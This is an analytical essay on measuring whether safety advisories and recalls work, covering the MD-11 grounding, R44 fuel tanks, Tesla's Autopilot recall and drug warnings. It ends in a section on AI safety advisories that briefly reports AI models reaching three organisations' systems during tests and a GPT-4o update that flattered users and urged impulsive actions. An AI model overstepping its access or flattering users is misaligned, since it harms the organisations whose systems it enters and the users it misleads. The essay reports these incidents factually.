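Replacement on these terms was bound to be slow. Investigators found ten failures in service over the 23 years before the crash of UPS Flight 2976. Suppose the world's fleet averaged 100 aircraft, with one of these bearings on each wing. Ten failures among 200 bearings in 23 years is about 0.2 percent a year. If operators had replaced only broken bearings, about 96 percent would still have had the groove in 2025, 17 years after the first letter. Operators probably replaced some others because of corrosion or during overhauls.

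The FAA grounded the MD-11 on 8 November 2025, four days after the crash. Six days later it extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, whose engine pylons are similar. The published order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), covers 167 aircraft on the US register and bars them from flying until operators have inspected them and made any corrections "using a method approved by" the manager of an FAA safety branch. It does not name the bearing or set an inspection interval, and the FAA describes it as an interim action.

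Leaving the method open allowed the FAA to act before anyone had established the cause and to approve a remedy later without rewriting the order. But an outsider cannot learn from the order what an airline must do to an MD-11 before it flies again.

In May 2026 the FAA approved "Boeing's protocol for safely returning MD-11 airplanes to service", according to an agency statement of 11 May quoted in Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. Airlines must replace a structural component before they fly the aircraft, Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. According to Aviation Week, the conditions are new spherical bearings and more frequent inspections. Boeing told operators how to inspect the aircraft but declined to elaborate publicly on the fix, the news site ArcaMax reported.

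The new bearing must be replaced after 4,000 cycles, so replacement no longer depends on a mechanic noticing that the bearing has broken. The earliest known failure of the old, grooved bearing came at 6,058 cycles, so the limit would leave a margin of about a third even if the new bearing were no better. Under this rule, the aircraft that crashed at 21,043 cycles would have been on its sixth bearing.

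It isn't clear whether this is the bearing that Boeing recommended in 2008. Kulisch describes a new part that FedEx and Boeing developed together. *FedEx starts returning MD-11Fs to service* (2026), by the aviation consultancy CAPA, reports that Boeing had to finish production and qualification testing. A restarted production line might need such tests even for an old design. But if Boeing changed the design again, it may have had doubts about the 2008 version, which would weaken the argument that fitting it everywhere would have prevented the crash.

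FedEx estimated that the grounding could cost up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. That is about $6 million for each of its 29 MD-11s. Much of it presumably came from six months without the aircraft, which a retrofit during scheduled heavy maintenance would have avoided. FedEx still considered the work worthwhile because it intends to fly the MD-11 until 2032, whereas UPS retired its MD-11s.

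### The fuel tanks of the Robinson R44

The Robinson R44, a four-seat helicopter, was originally built with two aluminium fuel tanks above the engine. On 21 March 2013, an R44 lifted off unexpectedly after landing at Bulli Tops in New South Wales, struck trees and rolled over. The four people aboard would probably have survived the impact, but leaking fuel caught fire and killed them all.

It was Australia's third such accident since 2011. In *Loss of control involving Robinson R44 helicopter VH-HWQ* (2015), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order repairs, compared the R44 with other light helicopters, using accidents in Australia and the United States from 1993 to 2013. Among accidents with serious or fatal injuries, fire followed the impact in 52 percent of those involving R44s with aluminium tanks, compared with 23 percent for other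 helicopters without a crash-resistant fuel system, which is designed to keep fuel from leaking or igniting in a crash.

From August 2009 Robinson built new R44s with flexible bladders inside the fuel tanks. The bladders can deform a long way without tearing. In December 2010 it used a service bulletin to tell owners of the roughly 4,000 older helicopters to fit bladder tanks by the end of 2014. The helicopter in a fatal fire at Jaspers Brush in February 2012 still had aluminium tanks, and the ATSB noted that the deadline for replacing them was almost three years away. After the fire, Robinson moved the deadline to the end of 2013, and in September 2012 it moved it again, to 30 April 2013. It also offered owners a financial incentive to fit the tanks early.

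By the time of the Bulli Tops accident, factories had installed or delivered about 1,800 kits worldwide, enough for 45 percent of the affected helicopters. The share was higher among the 392 Australian helicopters covered by the bulletin, but estimates of it varied widely.

| Evidence in March 2013 | Number | Share of 392 |
|---|---|---|
| Kits that Robinson said it had processed for Australia | Over 300 | Over 77% |
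| Kits that four maintenance firms had fitted or supplied | About 247 | 63% |
| Helicopters that owners told the regulator they had modified | 105 | 27% |

The first two rows include kits that may not have been installed. The third leaves out owners who had not replied to a letter from the regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), which had received 142 replies. The share of helicopters that had been modified was therefore between about a quarter and three-quarters. Inspecting a few dozen helicopters could have narrowed that range considerably.

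Many Australian owners probably already had to fit the tanks. Robinson's maintenance schedule made its bulletins mandatory, and Australian rules required owners who used that schedule to follow it. CASA thought the vast majority used it, but acknowledged that some might not realise this made the bulletins binding. In its February 2013 letter to owners, CASA quoted the rule but did not make the duty plain, saying only that it "strongly recommends" the tanks.

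ATSB's *Fitment of rubber, bladder-type fuel tanks to R44 helicopters* reports that by December 2012 CASA had drafted a proposal for its own binding order but was waiting to hear what the FAA intended to do. After the Bulli Tops accident, CASA first reminded owners of their existing duty and asked which of them used a different maintenance system. The ATSB pressed for further action, and in April 2013 Australian Aviation's *ATSB urges replacement of R44 tanks* reported the agency's concern that up to 100 R44s in the country were still at elevated risk. Australian workshops could fit about 35 kits a month, so they would have needed nearly three months to fit 100 helicopters.

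CASA issued the order on 29 April 2013. It required owners to comply with the bulletin "before further flight after 30 April 2013" (ATSB, 2013), so a helicopter without the new tanks was grounded from 1 May until it had them. The ATSB accepted the order as an adequate response on 30 April, before anyone could have counted the tanks fitted because of it. South Africa, New Zealand and the European Union later issued orders as well.

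The FAA recommended the tanks in a non-binding bulletin but declined to require them. It found no statistically significant difference between the share of all R44 accidents that ended in fire and the share for similar piston-engined helicopters. The ATSB objected that many minor accidents involve too little force to test a fuel tank, and so gave more weight to accidents with serious or fatal injuries.

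In a second study, the FAA looked only at fatal accidents over five years. Fire followed 8 of 16 R44 accidents, compared with 22 of 57 involving other light helicopters without certified crash-resistant systems. These were too few accidents to show whether the rates really differed. In the ATSB's larger sample, fire followed 67 percent of R44 accidents and 37 percent of the others. If those were the true rates, a study the size of the FAA's would fail to find a significant difference about four times in ten.

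The FAA's test was also weak in a more basic way, because it compared the R44 with other helicopters of its time, so a tank could pass if those helicopters burned just as often. The FAA answered that failing to meet a later design standard is not in itself an unsafe condition. The ATSB remained unconvinced and eventually closed its recommendation as "Not addressed", according to its *Fitment of bladder-type fuel tanks to R44 helicopters (US)*.

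By the time of the ATSB's 2015 report, Robinson had supplied kits for about 2,600 of the 4,000 helicopters, or 65 percent. The combination of a bulletin with a deadline, a discount and orders in several countries had therefore worked far better than waiting for tanks to wear out. But perhaps 1,400 helicopters or more still had the old tanks.

The early results for the new tanks were encouraging. Robinson knew of 30 accidents with serious or fatal injuries involving R44s with bladders, and fire followed seven of them, or 23 percent. If the rate had still been 52 percent, the chance of so few fires would have been well under 1 percent. However, Robinson's figures were worldwide and owners did not have to report accidents to it, so the figures are not strictly comparable with the ATSB's. Based on Robinson's figures, the bladders also appear to have lowered the R44's fire rate only to the average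 for light helicopters without crash-resistant systems.

### Changing only new designs

Since October 1994 the FAA has required crash-resistant fuel systems in new helicopter designs. The rule did not apply to designs the agency had already approved, so two decades later manufacturers were still building several older types without these systems, adding to the fleet with the faulty design.

The ATSB estimated that light helicopters without these systems had about eight fatal accidents with fires each year in Australia and the United States. Fire probably contributed to deaths in at least 30 percent of them, killing an average of two people per accident, or about five people a year.

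The argument for exempting old designs is that redesigning a fuel system and fitting it to thousands of helicopters takes a lot of money and engineering, and for some types nobody had developed a retrofit kit. That argument applies much less to helicopters still on the assembly line. The ATSB asked US and European regulators to act on both new and existing helicopters. The FAA agreed that continuing to build helicopters without these systems was a problem, but announced no plan to deal with it.

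A production-only change can also look more successful than it is. Suppose 4,000 helicopters have the old tank, none retires, and the factory builds 400 with the new one each year. After ten years, half of the fleet has the new tank, but 4,000 helicopters still have the old one.

### Updating vehicles remotely

Carmakers can change the software in a connected vehicle without an appointment or a mechanic. The consultancy Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) describes Tesla's 2014 recall, for voltage fluctuations that could cause fires, as the first widely recognised recall of this kind. NHTSA officials told GAO that a growing number of recalls can be carried out this way.

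NHTSA describes completion rates for recalls repaired by remote update as very high, but their advantage over other recalls is hard to quantify. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives each recall's rate after eight quarters, but doesn't identify which remedies manufacturers sent remotely. Envorso counts a recall as remotely repairable if its description mentions a remote update, so its count doesn't show how many cars installed the update.

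Figures for all software recalls cannot be used instead, because some of those repairs still need a dealer. Recall Masters, a recall-data company, counted 119 software recalls covering 8.19 million vehicles in 2025, according to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026). The company also found that the completion rate for all recalls stalls between 75 and 87 percent in the long term.

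Comparing remote updates with the 62.1 percent completion rate that NHTSA calculated for major manufacturers' recalls from 2018 to 2022 would exaggerate their benefit, because cars that can receive remote updates tend to be new, and recalls already reach 84 percent of cars up to three years old. The gain may be larger as these cars age. A manufacturer can update a ten-year-old car that still connects without knowing who owns it, whereas recalls now reach about a third of cars that age.

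Some cars will miss the update. They may be parked in underground garages, their data service may have ended, or their owners may keep postponing the installation. Suppose a manufacturer sends an update to 100,000 cars and 92,000 install it. The manufacturer then writes to the owners of the other 8,000 and offers to install it at a dealer. If 62 percent come in, about 3,000 cars remain without the update. If these owners behave more like owners of old cars and only 34 percent come in, about 5,300 remain. Both results depend on the follow-up letter, and both are far better than the 38,000 cars left unrepaired by a workshop recall with a 62 percent completion rate.

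The manufacturer also has to count the cars that confirm they are running the new version. A server's record of having sent the update, like a dispatch log for letters, does not show that anything was done after it was sent. Confirmation from the car is good evidence of installation, and better than the evidence NHTSA gets for workshop repairs, which it cannot verify. It does not show that the new software is safer, a question NHTSA went on to investigate after Tesla's Autopilot recall.

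The speed of a remote update is dangerous if the update has a fault, because the fault can reach every car overnight. Dealers repairing 2,000 cars a week would probably notice a serious new problem before it reached most of the fleet.

The usual precaution is to update a small group first. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes one failure a week for every 1,000 cars. If the manufacturer sends the update to 5,000 cars and waits a week, it can expect five failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 percent. Sending the update to all 100,000 cars at once would cause about 100 failures in that week.

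Waiting a week leaves the original defect in the other 95,000 cars. If that defect injures one person a year for every 10,000 cars, the delay causes an expected 0.18 injuries, which is acceptable to avoid 95 failures unless the failures are trivial. But a small trial can miss rare faults. If the new fault caused only one failure a week for every 100,000 cars, a trial of 5,000 cars would have about a 5 percent chance of revealing it in a week. The manufacturer therefore also needs a quick way to restore the old version.

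NHTSA has reason to watch over-the-air recalls closely, even though owners seldom cause delays. It classes them all as high-risk, along with recalls involving new technology.

### When a temporary measure is right

A redesign doesn't help until someone has designed, tested and manufactured it. Suppose a defect in 1,000 machines causes an expected 0.1 accidents a year across all of them. Inspections prevent 80 percent of these accidents, and a new part that removes the defect will be ready in two years.

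| Choice | Expected accidents over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.0 |
| Inspect for 20 years | 0.4 |
| Wait two years, then fit the new part | 0.2 |
| Inspect for two years, then fit the new part | 0.04 |

The inspections are well worth doing for two years, but they are a poor reason to cancel the new part. If the machines had only three years of service left, however, the new part would protect them for just one year and prevent an expected 0.02 accidents. That might not justify the cost of fitting it or the risk of damaging something else.

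An interim measure is therefore right when it lowers the risk immediately, owners cannot yet get or fit the redesign, and the remaining risk is tolerable until they can. If that risk is too high, operators should stop using the equipment. The FAA had little choice but to ground the MD-11 in November 2025 because it did not yet know what inspectors should look for.

The R44 was a harder case because, after the fire at Jaspers Brush, there were too few bladder tanks to refit every helicopter at once. Grounding them all immediately would have kept many out of service while the factory made more tanks. ATSB's *Bladder-type fuel tank retrofit* accepted the deadline of December 2013 for this reason, but called the remaining risk "significant". Robinson also had owners replace a switch that could ignite leaking fuel, and had earlier issued changes to the fuel lines and filter to make leaks less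 likely.

The helicopter at Bulli Tops had the new switch and the changes to its fuel lines and filter, but not the bladder tanks. These measures were sensible but not enough to make a long wait for the tanks safe.

When parts are scarce, the issuer can shorten the wait for the people most exposed by having the equipment they use fixed first. In March 2013 CASA knew of 26 charter helicopters that still had the old tanks. At 35 kits a month, Australian workshops could have refitted all of them in less than four weeks by doing them before the helicopters that carried only their owners.

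## Measuring whether the risk fell

Robinson's accident figures for the R44 suggested that the new fuel tanks were preventing fires. A count of fitted kits could not have shown this. An issuer needs separate evidence on whether operators did the work, whether people kept working differently afterwards, and whether failures declined.

| Question | What to measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
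| Did operators do the work? | Completion rate, checked on a sample of units | The work may be done and the remedy may still not help |
| Did people go on working differently? | Repeat inspections done on time, the same defect found again, drivers' responses to warnings | People may take more care while someone is watching |
| Did failures decline? | Failures or accidents per flight hour, cycle or mile | The events may be too rare, or may have declined for another reason |

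Whether operators keep up a new habit matters mainly when the remedy is a new procedure or a repeated inspection. The number of failures has to be divided by hours or miles of use, because the amount of use can change too. UPS, for example, will have no more bearing failures on its MD-11s because it has retired them.

### How the figures mislead

Accidents are usually too rare to show whether a remedy works. In the earlier example of 200 airliners with a faulty valve, the issuer would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no accident in five years even if every operator ignored the notice.

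Valve failures are ten times as common as the accidents they cause, so they make a better measure. At the old rate, operators would expect three failures in five years and have only a 5 percent chance of seeing none. As a rule of thumb, if nothing fails in a given number of hours, an issuer can be 95 percent confident that the true hourly failure rate is below three divided by that number. Counting failures assumes that each one is as dangerous as before. A new valve that failed half as often but always jammed shut could look like an improvement and cause more accidents.

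Reports can also rise after an advisory because people know what to look for. Suppose 100 brackets crack each year and operators report 20 of them. After an advisory, only 50 crack, but operators report 40. The issuer sees reports double even though the number of cracks has halved. Dividing the cracks found by the number of inspections helps, if operators report clean results too.

An issuer may send an advisory after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better anyway. If a part fails twice a year on average and the issuer writes to operators after a year with six failures, a return to the average will look as if the advisory cut failures by two-thirds. Several years of earlier data guard against this mistake. To account for other changes made at the same time, such as a new lubricant or shorter flights, the issuer also needs to look at similar equipment that the advisory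 did not cover.

Comparing units that have the remedy with units that don't is often misleading, because careful operators tend to comply first. Suppose careful operators have one failure per 100,000 hours, everyone else has three, and only the careful operators fit the new part. Aircraft with the new part will fail a third as often as the others, even if the part is no better than the old one. The issuer can instead compare each operator with its own earlier record, or draw lots to decide who gets the new part first.

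### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall shows that a high completion rate can be weak evidence that the risk fell. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA had been investigating crashes in which drivers apparently relied on Autopilot too much.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489, mostly because there was too little information, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. At least 13 of the remaining 467 were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and inspired confidence, but did too little to keep drivers attentive.

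Tesla agreed to a remedy in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

| Problem | Change in the software |
|---|---|
| A driver nudges the wheel and cancels the steering without noticing, while the cruise control stays on | An optional setting that cancels both, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
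| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, on the Model 3 and Model Y only |

All five changes depend on how the driver responds, and none makes the car better at recognising a parked fire engine. Installing the software is therefore more like delivering a warning than replacing a part.

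Tesla delivered the update remotely to almost every car. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars, or 90 percent, had it in the first report, and 98.8 percent had it by the end of 2025. Tesla listed no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported in those two years. That is implausible for two million cars, some more than ten years old, so the remaining 1.2 percent probably includes wrecks.

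On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. Updated cars had crashed, and the agency's first tests of the new software had raised doubts. Drivers had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily switch it off again. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same dangers.

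### What 20 crashes can show

NHTSA had found 20 crashes of cars with the update. They can be set beside the 467 from before the recall:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

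The mix is almost identical, as one would expect if the update had either done nothing or halved all three types. The crashes prove that the remedy does not prevent every accident it was meant to prevent, but they do not prove that it prevents none.

To tell these possibilities apart, NHTSA needs to know how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. Twenty crashes would be one per 5 million miles if the cars had driven 100 million miles, but one per 20 million if they had driven 400 million.

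NHTSA's summary lists no injuries or deaths in the 20 crashes, but that is weak evidence of improvement. About 3 percent of the earlier crashes were fatal, and at that rate 20 crashes would include no deaths 57 percent of the time.

The agency's own test is more informative because it doesn't depend on a crash rate. Staff at its research centre covered the driver-monitoring camera, compared the old and new software, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This result applies only when the camera is covered, and the update may do more when it isn't.

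The optional setting makes the completion rate even less useful. On cars already on the road, the setting stays off until the driver turns it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. If one driver in ten switched it on, 98.8 percent of cars would have the software but only about 10 percent would have that protection. Five of the 20 crashes were of the type the setting is meant to prevent, but they are evidence of how well it works only if it was on. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows engagement, so the remedy did not stay the same.

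### The data NHTSA asked for

In its letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage it would need for a proper comparison, split into three groups: Autopilot in use with the update, Autopilot in use without it, and Autopilot not in use. The last group matters because drivers who find the new warnings annoying may stop using Autopilot. Their later crashes would no longer count as Autopilot crashes, even if they were driving no more safely.

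Drivers could also have moved to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which the query excludes. The agency asked when each car had used that system, including during free trials. It defined an Autopilot crash as one in which Autopilot was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched off just before the car hit something.

NHTSA asked for weekly counts of the warnings for drivers to put their hands on the wheel. These counts will be hard to interpret on their own, because a rise could mean that drivers were paying less attention or that the software had become stricter, and a fall could mean the reverse. Drivers' response times to the warnings would be a better sign of changed behaviour.

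In the letter, NHTSA also asked how Tesla learns of crashes, when it began using each source and how its searches had changed. If Tesla became better at finding crashes in early 2024, the count would rise even if crashes were no more frequent. NHTSA asked how many crashes Tesla had expected to prevent, and how many it had prevented, with each of two updates outside the recall, one for hydroplaning and one for high-speed collisions in turn lanes. If fewer cars now spin off wet roads, the reason might be the hydroplaning update rather than the recall.

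Finally, the agency requested the date each car installed the recall software and the identity of every car that crashed. With both lists, analysts could compare the same cars before and after the update. That would remove most of the effect of differences between careful and careless drivers, but not the effects of other updates or of seasonal changes such as worse weather in winter.

Tesla said in its defect notice that it did not agree with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). NHTSA, however, describes its analysis as consistent with Tesla's own statement that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla could concede that without accepting that Autopilot was to blame for the crashes.

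Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, was harsher, saying in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". He also read the letter as evidence that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. The covered-camera test and the optional setting support his first point, but the second goes beyond the evidence in the letter, since NHTSA was still asking for the mileage that would settle it.

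Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024. More than two years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

### How other Tesla cases ended

NHTSA has closed several other Tesla investigations in 2026. In April it ended one into a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone (CNA, *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software*). The incidents were few and minor, nobody had reported an injury, and Tesla had updated the software. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect. In July it closed a case about unexpected braking in 695,000 cars because it had seen little hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Both decisions rested largely on the mild consequences. NHTSA can't use that reasoning for Autopilot, because people died in the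 earlier crashes.

A third case, about loss of power steering, comes closer to testing a remedy. Reuters' *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs* explains that the recall software protects circuit-board components from excess voltage. Complaints fell after its release, according to The EV Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla power steering investigation*, and the agency said it would keep monitoring the remedy.

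The update is a fairly convincing explanation for the fall in complaints, because the software acts directly on the cause of the fault and does not need the driver to do anything. A similar fall for Autopilot would be much weaker evidence. Even for this fault, the fall is not conclusive, because all the cars were from one model year and the weakest boards may already have failed.

### Recalls and accident rates

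Insurance records can show whether recalls reduce harm across many models. HLDI, an insurers' research institute, studied vehicles recalled for defects that could cause fires. Insurance Journal's *How seriously should a vehicle owner take a recall notice?* (2014) reports that these vehicles had 23 percent more fire claims than others before the recall and 12 percent more afterwards.

About half of the excess therefore disappeared. An HLDI vice president suggested that the rest might come from vehicles whose owners ignored the notice. That is plausible, but some remedies may have been weak, or the recalled models may catch fire more often for reasons the recall did not address.

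The study also shows that such a comparison takes a lot of data. Fires that don't follow a crash lead to only about 2.6 claims per 10,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle insured for one year). At that rate, the improvement is a drop from roughly 3.2 claims to 2.9. To have a four in five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about six million vehicle years before the recall and as many after it, which is more than any fleet of airliners could supply.

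In *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?*, Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011) combined recall data with individual US drivers' records of accidents of all kinds, grouping drivers by vehicle model to follow each group over time. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in a model's recall rate reduces its accidents by between 0.78 and 1.6 percent. The effect was stronger for recalls classed as hazardous, and especially strong for accidents with injuries when they counted only vehicles more likely to have been at fault. Repairs that prevented accidents would probably produce this pattern.

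The size of the effect is harder to accept. If it held for larger changes, doubling a model's recall rate would cut its accidents by roughly 8 to 16 percent. The Cato Institute's *Do auto recalls benefit public* (2009), an article sceptical of vehicle regulation, argues that vehicle faults contribute to very few crashes and that human error causes nearly all of them. If that is right, even perfect repairs could not prevent so many accidents. Some owners may drive more carefully after a recall letter, or models with more recalls may differ in ways the economists could not measure. The economists studied how often manufacturers recalled a model, not how many owners got the repair, so the result does not show what a higher completion rate would achieve.

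Human error and vehicle faults are harder to separate than the Cato article implies. A driver who stops watching the road while using Autopilot has made an error, but NHTSA considered that error foreseeable and asked for changes to the car.

### Warnings about medicines

Controlled studies of engineering advisories are scarce, but medical researchers have tested comparable notices about drugs. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened to prescriptions after regulators in Canada, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States warned of a drug's risks.

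They used an interrupted time series. For each drug, they fitted a trend to 24 months of prescriptions before the advisory and projected it forward. They treated the month of the advisory as a transition, then compared the next 11 months with the projection. To allow for other influences, they subtracted the change in a control. For 14 of the 24 advisories, the control was a country that had not issued a similar warning at the time, and for the others it was an earlier period. For example, if prescriptions ended up 10 percent below trend in the country with the warning and 4 percent below trend in the control country, they would attribute a drop of 6 percentage points to the advisory.

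The researchers kept 24 of 128 advisories. They dropped those that came within six months of another measure and those about drugs whose use was already changing erratically. These exclusions make it easier to attribute a change to the advisory, but they may also have removed the most urgent warnings, if regulators tend to combine those with other measures.

Prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 10.9 percent) after the 20 advisories that did not concern the dose. After the four that did, the amount prescribed fell by 1.9 percent, but the interval ran from a 17 percent fall to a 13 percent rise, which is too wide to tell whether the amount rose or fell.

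Morrow and colleagues call the effects variable, and the width of the first interval roughly indicates how much they varied. If the 20 estimates had about equal weight, they would typically lie about 12 percentage points from the average. Prescriptions would then have risen relative to the control after perhaps three advisories in ten. Some of that spread is statistical noise, but an issuer could not safely assume that any one advisory had the average effect.

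Explicit advice on prescribing made no detectable difference. An earlier review of British warnings, which Morrow and colleagues cite, however, found that prescribing changed by 34 percent when regulators restricted a drug's use and by 11 percent when they only told doctors to be aware of a risk. Morrow and colleagues considered the earlier literature uneven in quality and likely to favour striking results. But they compared subgroups only after seeing the main data, and 20 advisories are too few to rule out a useful effect.

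The same warning can have different effects in different countries. *Impact of EU regulatory label changes for diclofenac* covers a European warning against giving the painkiller to people with certain heart and circulation problems. Doctors in Denmark, England, the Netherlands and Scotland immediately started fewer of these patients on it, but the size of the drop varied by country, and some patients who should not have taken the drug still received it.

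Little of this gives an aircraft or plant engineer a usable number. The 5.8 percent fall in prescriptions can't be read as a completion rate, because a doctor can read a warning, judge correctly that a patient still needs the drug and prescribe it again, whereas an operator who leaves a cracking bracket in place has not fixed anything. Doctors also repeat the decision every month, and databases record it for millions of patients, while a mechanic fits a new bracket once. The advisories in the study were warnings, so they resemble service letters more than airworthiness directives.

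Prescription counts don't measure harm, either. Goedecke (2018) reviewed 153 studies of measures to make medicines safer and found that 55 percent tracked drug use, while only 27 percent examined patients' health. Few looked for unintended effects, such as patients switching to another risky drug. Maintenance has the same gap when an issuer counts new parts but not the damage mechanics do while fitting them.

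The method carries over better than the results. Regulators often, but not always, copy one another's orders, which leaves few countries to compare. Australia required bladder tanks in the R44 helicopter in April 2013, while the United States only recommended them. With monthly counts of modified helicopters from both countries, someone could have measured how many extra helicopters were modified because of the order.

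### How much risk a remedy removes

Issuers can combine the completion rate with the quality of the remedy to estimate how much the risk has fallen. Suppose operators fit a new part to 90 of 100 machines, and it removes 80 percent of the risk on each. If every machine is equally dangerous to begin with, the total risk falls by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72 percent.

Now suppose that before the work, each of the 90 repaired machines carried one unit of risk and each of the ten unrepaired machines carried three. The total was then 90 plus 30, or 120 units. The remedy removes 80 percent of the 90 units, which is 72 units, or only 60 percent of the total.

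In general, if c is the share repaired, e is the share of risk the remedy removes from a repaired unit, and k is how many times riskier the unrepaired units are, the share of the total risk removed is

e × c / (c + k × (1 − c)).

The value of k also affects what the issuer should do next. It could persuade the owners of five more machines to do the work, or improve the remedy so that it removes 90 percent of the risk.

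| Situation | Risk removed if all machines are equally risky | Risk removed if the unrepaired tenth carried three times the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90 repaired, remedy removes 80% | 72% | 60% |
| 95 repaired, remedy removes 80% | 76% | 70% |
| 90 repaired, remedy removes 90% | 81% | 68% |

If all the machines are equally risky, the better remedy reduces risk more than pursuing the owners of unrepaired machines. Pursuing those owners is slightly better if their machines are more dangerous than the rest.

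Unrepaired units may well be the more dangerous ones, which makes k greater than one. Takata airbags deteriorated with age and heat, and owners of old cars are the least likely to respond to a recall. But k can also be less than one. A car that misses a remote update because it has been parked in a garage for a year poses no danger on the road. Issuers can estimate k from what they know about the remaining units, such as their age, hours and climate.

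For Autopilot, k hardly matters. Even if the 1.2 percent of cars without the update were ten times as risky as the rest, a remedy that removed 80 percent of the risk in each updated car would still remove about 72 percent of the total. A remedy that removed only 10 percent of the risk in each car could not remove more than 10 percent of the total, even if every car installed it. NHTSA was therefore right to investigate the software and not the cars without the update. When recalled cars are at least ten years old, owners get only about a third of them repaired, so even a perfect remedy would leave two-thirds of the risk if all the cars were equally dangerous.

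## Following up AI safety advisories

Almost every Tesla had the Autopilot update installed within two years, but NHTSA still doubted that the remedy worked. The developer of a hosted AI model can spread a change faster, because users get the new version as soon as the developer switches to it. With other AI fixes, the developer may not know who needs to act.

### What counts as an AI safety advisory

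AI has no equivalent of aviation's system for grading notices by how binding they are, and companies have published some of the most important AI notices without calling them advisories.

A developer may write to deployers about a weakness in a model and tell them which permissions or settings to change. Maintainers of AI software, or researchers who find a flaw in it, publish vulnerability notices, usually with a number from a shared public list. Governments send alerts and sometimes order their own agencies to act on them. Companies also publish incident disclosures, which describe what went wrong with their own models.

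Incident disclosures often request no action, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other AI developers to review their own tests. It described how Anthropic's models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. A month later, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of such a case. Whether or not Anthropic's appeal prompted the scan, METR's statement is the kind of reply an issuer wants because it comes from a named organisation and gives a result.

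Incident databases are less useful for follow-up because their entries don't list recipients who could be contacted afterwards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and its entry on these tests, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), has an AI-generated summary. Researchers can use such entries to count events.

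### Who can carry out the fix

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had it by 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day.

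OpenAI rolled back GPT‑4o on its own servers, where it could see which version was answering, so users did not have to receive a notice, decide whether it applied to them or install anything. OpenAI could not undo the conversations people had already had, and a count of restored accounts would not have shown whether the older version was safe. The rollback was an interim measure. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was still testing new fixes.

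For other fixes the developer has to rely on somebody else:

| Who must act | Example | What the developer can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Restoring an older version of a hosted model | Which version answers each request | Harm already done, or harm users don't report |
| The deployer | Making an AI agent ask a person before it deletes files | Requests sent to the model, if the contract allows | What the deployer's own software does with the answers |
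| Everyone with a copy of an open-weight model | Replacing the copy with a corrected one | Downloads from sites it controls | Who runs which copy, and where |

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. Even when the developer hosts the model, the deployer's program often performs any deletions. Each request to the model normally lists the tools it may use, so the developer could notice if a deployer removed the deletion tool. If the deployer keeps the tool but adds an approval step in its own program, the developer sees no difference.

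Each holder of an open-weight model has to download the corrected version, test it and stop using the old one. Holders who have trained their copy further may have to repeat that training. A download count is weaker evidence that operators have acted than Robinson's count of fuel-tank kits for the R44, because each kit fits one helicopter, while a downloaded model may be installed on a thousand computers or on none.

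### The dispute over Ray

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many computers. In 2023 security researchers reported that anyone who could reach a Ray system over a network could run jobs on it without logging in. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that this was a defect. It instructed users in the documentation to keep Ray inside a network they controlled, so it considered exposing the system to the internet to be the mistake. The entry in the public list of vulnerabilities was marked "disputed".

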